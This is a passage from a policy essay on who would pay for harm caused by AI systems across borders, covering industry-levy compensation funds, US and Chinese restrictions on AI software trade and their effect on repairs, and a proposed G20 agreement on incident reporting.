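A fund for AI would need to base its levy on something other than tonnes of oil. For taxis, this could be rides. D's ten customers, with 200 taxis each, together give 14.6 million rides a year. A levy of 0.05 per ride would raise 730,000 a year, enough to cover the 600,000 that O could not recover from D. It would not be enough if one bad update injured 20 people and left D owing 12 million, because raising that much would take more than 16 years. The fund would need reserves, its own insurance or a government guarantee.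 It would also need to recover money from D or charge D more after an accident, since otherwise careful developers' customers would pay for D's mistakes.

Providers of hosted systems could pay in a similar way, perhaps according to their revenue in each country. If a model's weights are open, there may be no sale, ride or subscription to charge for.

### Who would pay for an international fund?

Tran draws four ideas from these and other schemes: strict liability, collective compensation funds, a single party to answer claims, and the sharing of large risks between countries. Tran expects a workable system to combine them in layers but chooses not to design one.

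The most generous precedent is the programme that the World Health Organization and its partners set up to compensate people in poorer countries who were injured by COVID-19 vaccines. Victims did not have to prove that anyone was careless, and the programme covered countries with weak courts and even conflict zones. A similar programme would suit a patient who was misdiagnosed by a foreign AI tool and could not afford to sue.

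But the vaccines protected the public in an emergency, while much AI mainly earns money for private companies. Tran warns that public guarantees could let these companies keep the profits while taxpayers bear the losses. Companies might then take more risks, and governments might compete to regulate them less. According to Tran, few scholars want the state to underwrite such a scheme fully, except where governments deploy the AI or help develop it. A levy on the industry largely avoids this objection, at least until a loss exceeds the fund.

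A shortage of state capacity is harder to overcome. If a treaty required €700 million of private cover, many countries' insurance markets could not supply it. If each country set its own minimum, as the Vienna Convention allows, victims of the same faulty update might receive full compensation in one country and very little in another. A country also needs officials who can examine claims, and the countries with the fewest specialists are often the ones that import all their AI.

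Sovereignty is another obstacle. Governments in the nuclear negotiations asked why a country with few or no reactors should help cover damage from a neighbour's riskier plants, and a country without an AI industry could ask the same about American and Chinese models. Charging the countries where developers are based could answer this objection, but the United States and China would have to accept the largest bills and agree on what counts as an AI incident. Tran doubts that such strategic rivals would trust each other enough to do so.

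Oweke sees the United Nations as the natural place to negotiate, since every country has a seat there, including those that use AI but develop little of it. Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, considers existing international efforts too narrow, too exclusive or impossible to enforce. The UN could at least broker agreements for particular fields, such as health, and at most its work could lead to binding treaties or shape national laws. It already has a mandate for a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments.

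The case for starting with one field is persuasive. ICAO, a UN agency, succeeded partly because it dealt only with aviation. But Oweke's essay does not propose a rule on compensation, and giving every country a seat can slow agreement. Article 83 bis was voluntary and cost governments little, yet it took 17 years to come into force.

### What states do without an agreement

A government that cannot get another country's cooperation can restrict what its companies buy or sell. In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce banned certain software and hardware in connected passenger cars from suppliers with close enough ties to China or Russia. The software ban covers automated driving software and software that connects a car to outside networks, starting with model year 2027. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030. The department worried that a foreign government could use the software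 or hardware to collect data or take control of cars, much as Ruter worried about its buses.

This removes the problem of holding a Chinese developer to account, because the developer is no longer involved. But the rule also makes older software harder to repair. Carmakers can keep using software from before 17 March 2026, provided that no company with the forbidden ties maintains or alters it after that date. If somebody finds a dangerous fault in the old code, the company that wrote it cannot fix it without bringing the software under the ban. Another company would have to do the work, possibly without the original test records.

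China may also restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026, its government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited items include large models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve critical infrastructure or defence. Other technologies would need a licence. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a large model's core technology would need one if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable.

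Whether these controls could stop a Chinese developer from repairing a system abroad depends mostly on how the developer delivers it. This is because the main test, according to the commerce ministry's explanation in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| Delivery | Position under the draft | Likely effect on repairs |
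|---|---|---|
| Hosted in China and used over a network | Outside the controls | None |
| Lightweight software on a local device | Outside the controls | Probably none |
| Restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers | Inside the controls | A correction might need a licence |
| Open weights | Outside once public; simplified licensing for new releases | Probably little |

If D were Chinese, its taxis would probably be in the second row, and the ministry also excludes products made with the listed technologies. The risk is greater for a foreign hospital that runs a restricted, unpublished model on its own servers to keep patients' data at home. 荣 cites ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, as a model that is above the size threshold and not open. The hospital could use such a model over the internet without a licence, but the data would then leave its servers.

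The ministry has not explained how it would treat corrections to an AI system that a customer already has. Under its approach to solar technology, companies would need a licence to install, adjust, improve or upgrade a production line abroad. If it treated AI the same way, a hospital might have to wait for an official in Beijing to approve the correction of a faulty alarm. A standing licence for safety corrections would avoid this and would fit easily into an agreement between two countries.

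Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology or license it for use abroad. 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), the official announcement, applies this requirement to exports already under way, which might include a long support contract. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a state media account, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within days. This suggests registration is quick for well-known companies, but it is weak evidence about licences, which the government can refuse.

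Export controls could also hinder an investigation. D might need permission to give its source code to B's investigators, or to leave a copy with a neutral company in B. B would be wise to ask about this before it grants the first permit, while D still has a reason to apply for that permission.

### The Manchester Compact

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States and China, despite their rivalry, set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. Two governments can evidently agree to warn each other about incidents without first agreeing on who pays for the harm.

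On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

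The proposal does not yet define an incident, set a deadline or specify which country's authority should receive the report. It also does not cover operators or compensation. The same announcement is much more precise about a planned British bill, which would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

This vagueness is normal early in a negotiation. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so even a modest rule on incidents would cover most of the leading developers. For the taxis, the most useful rule would require any authority that receives an incident report to pass it to every country running the same software.
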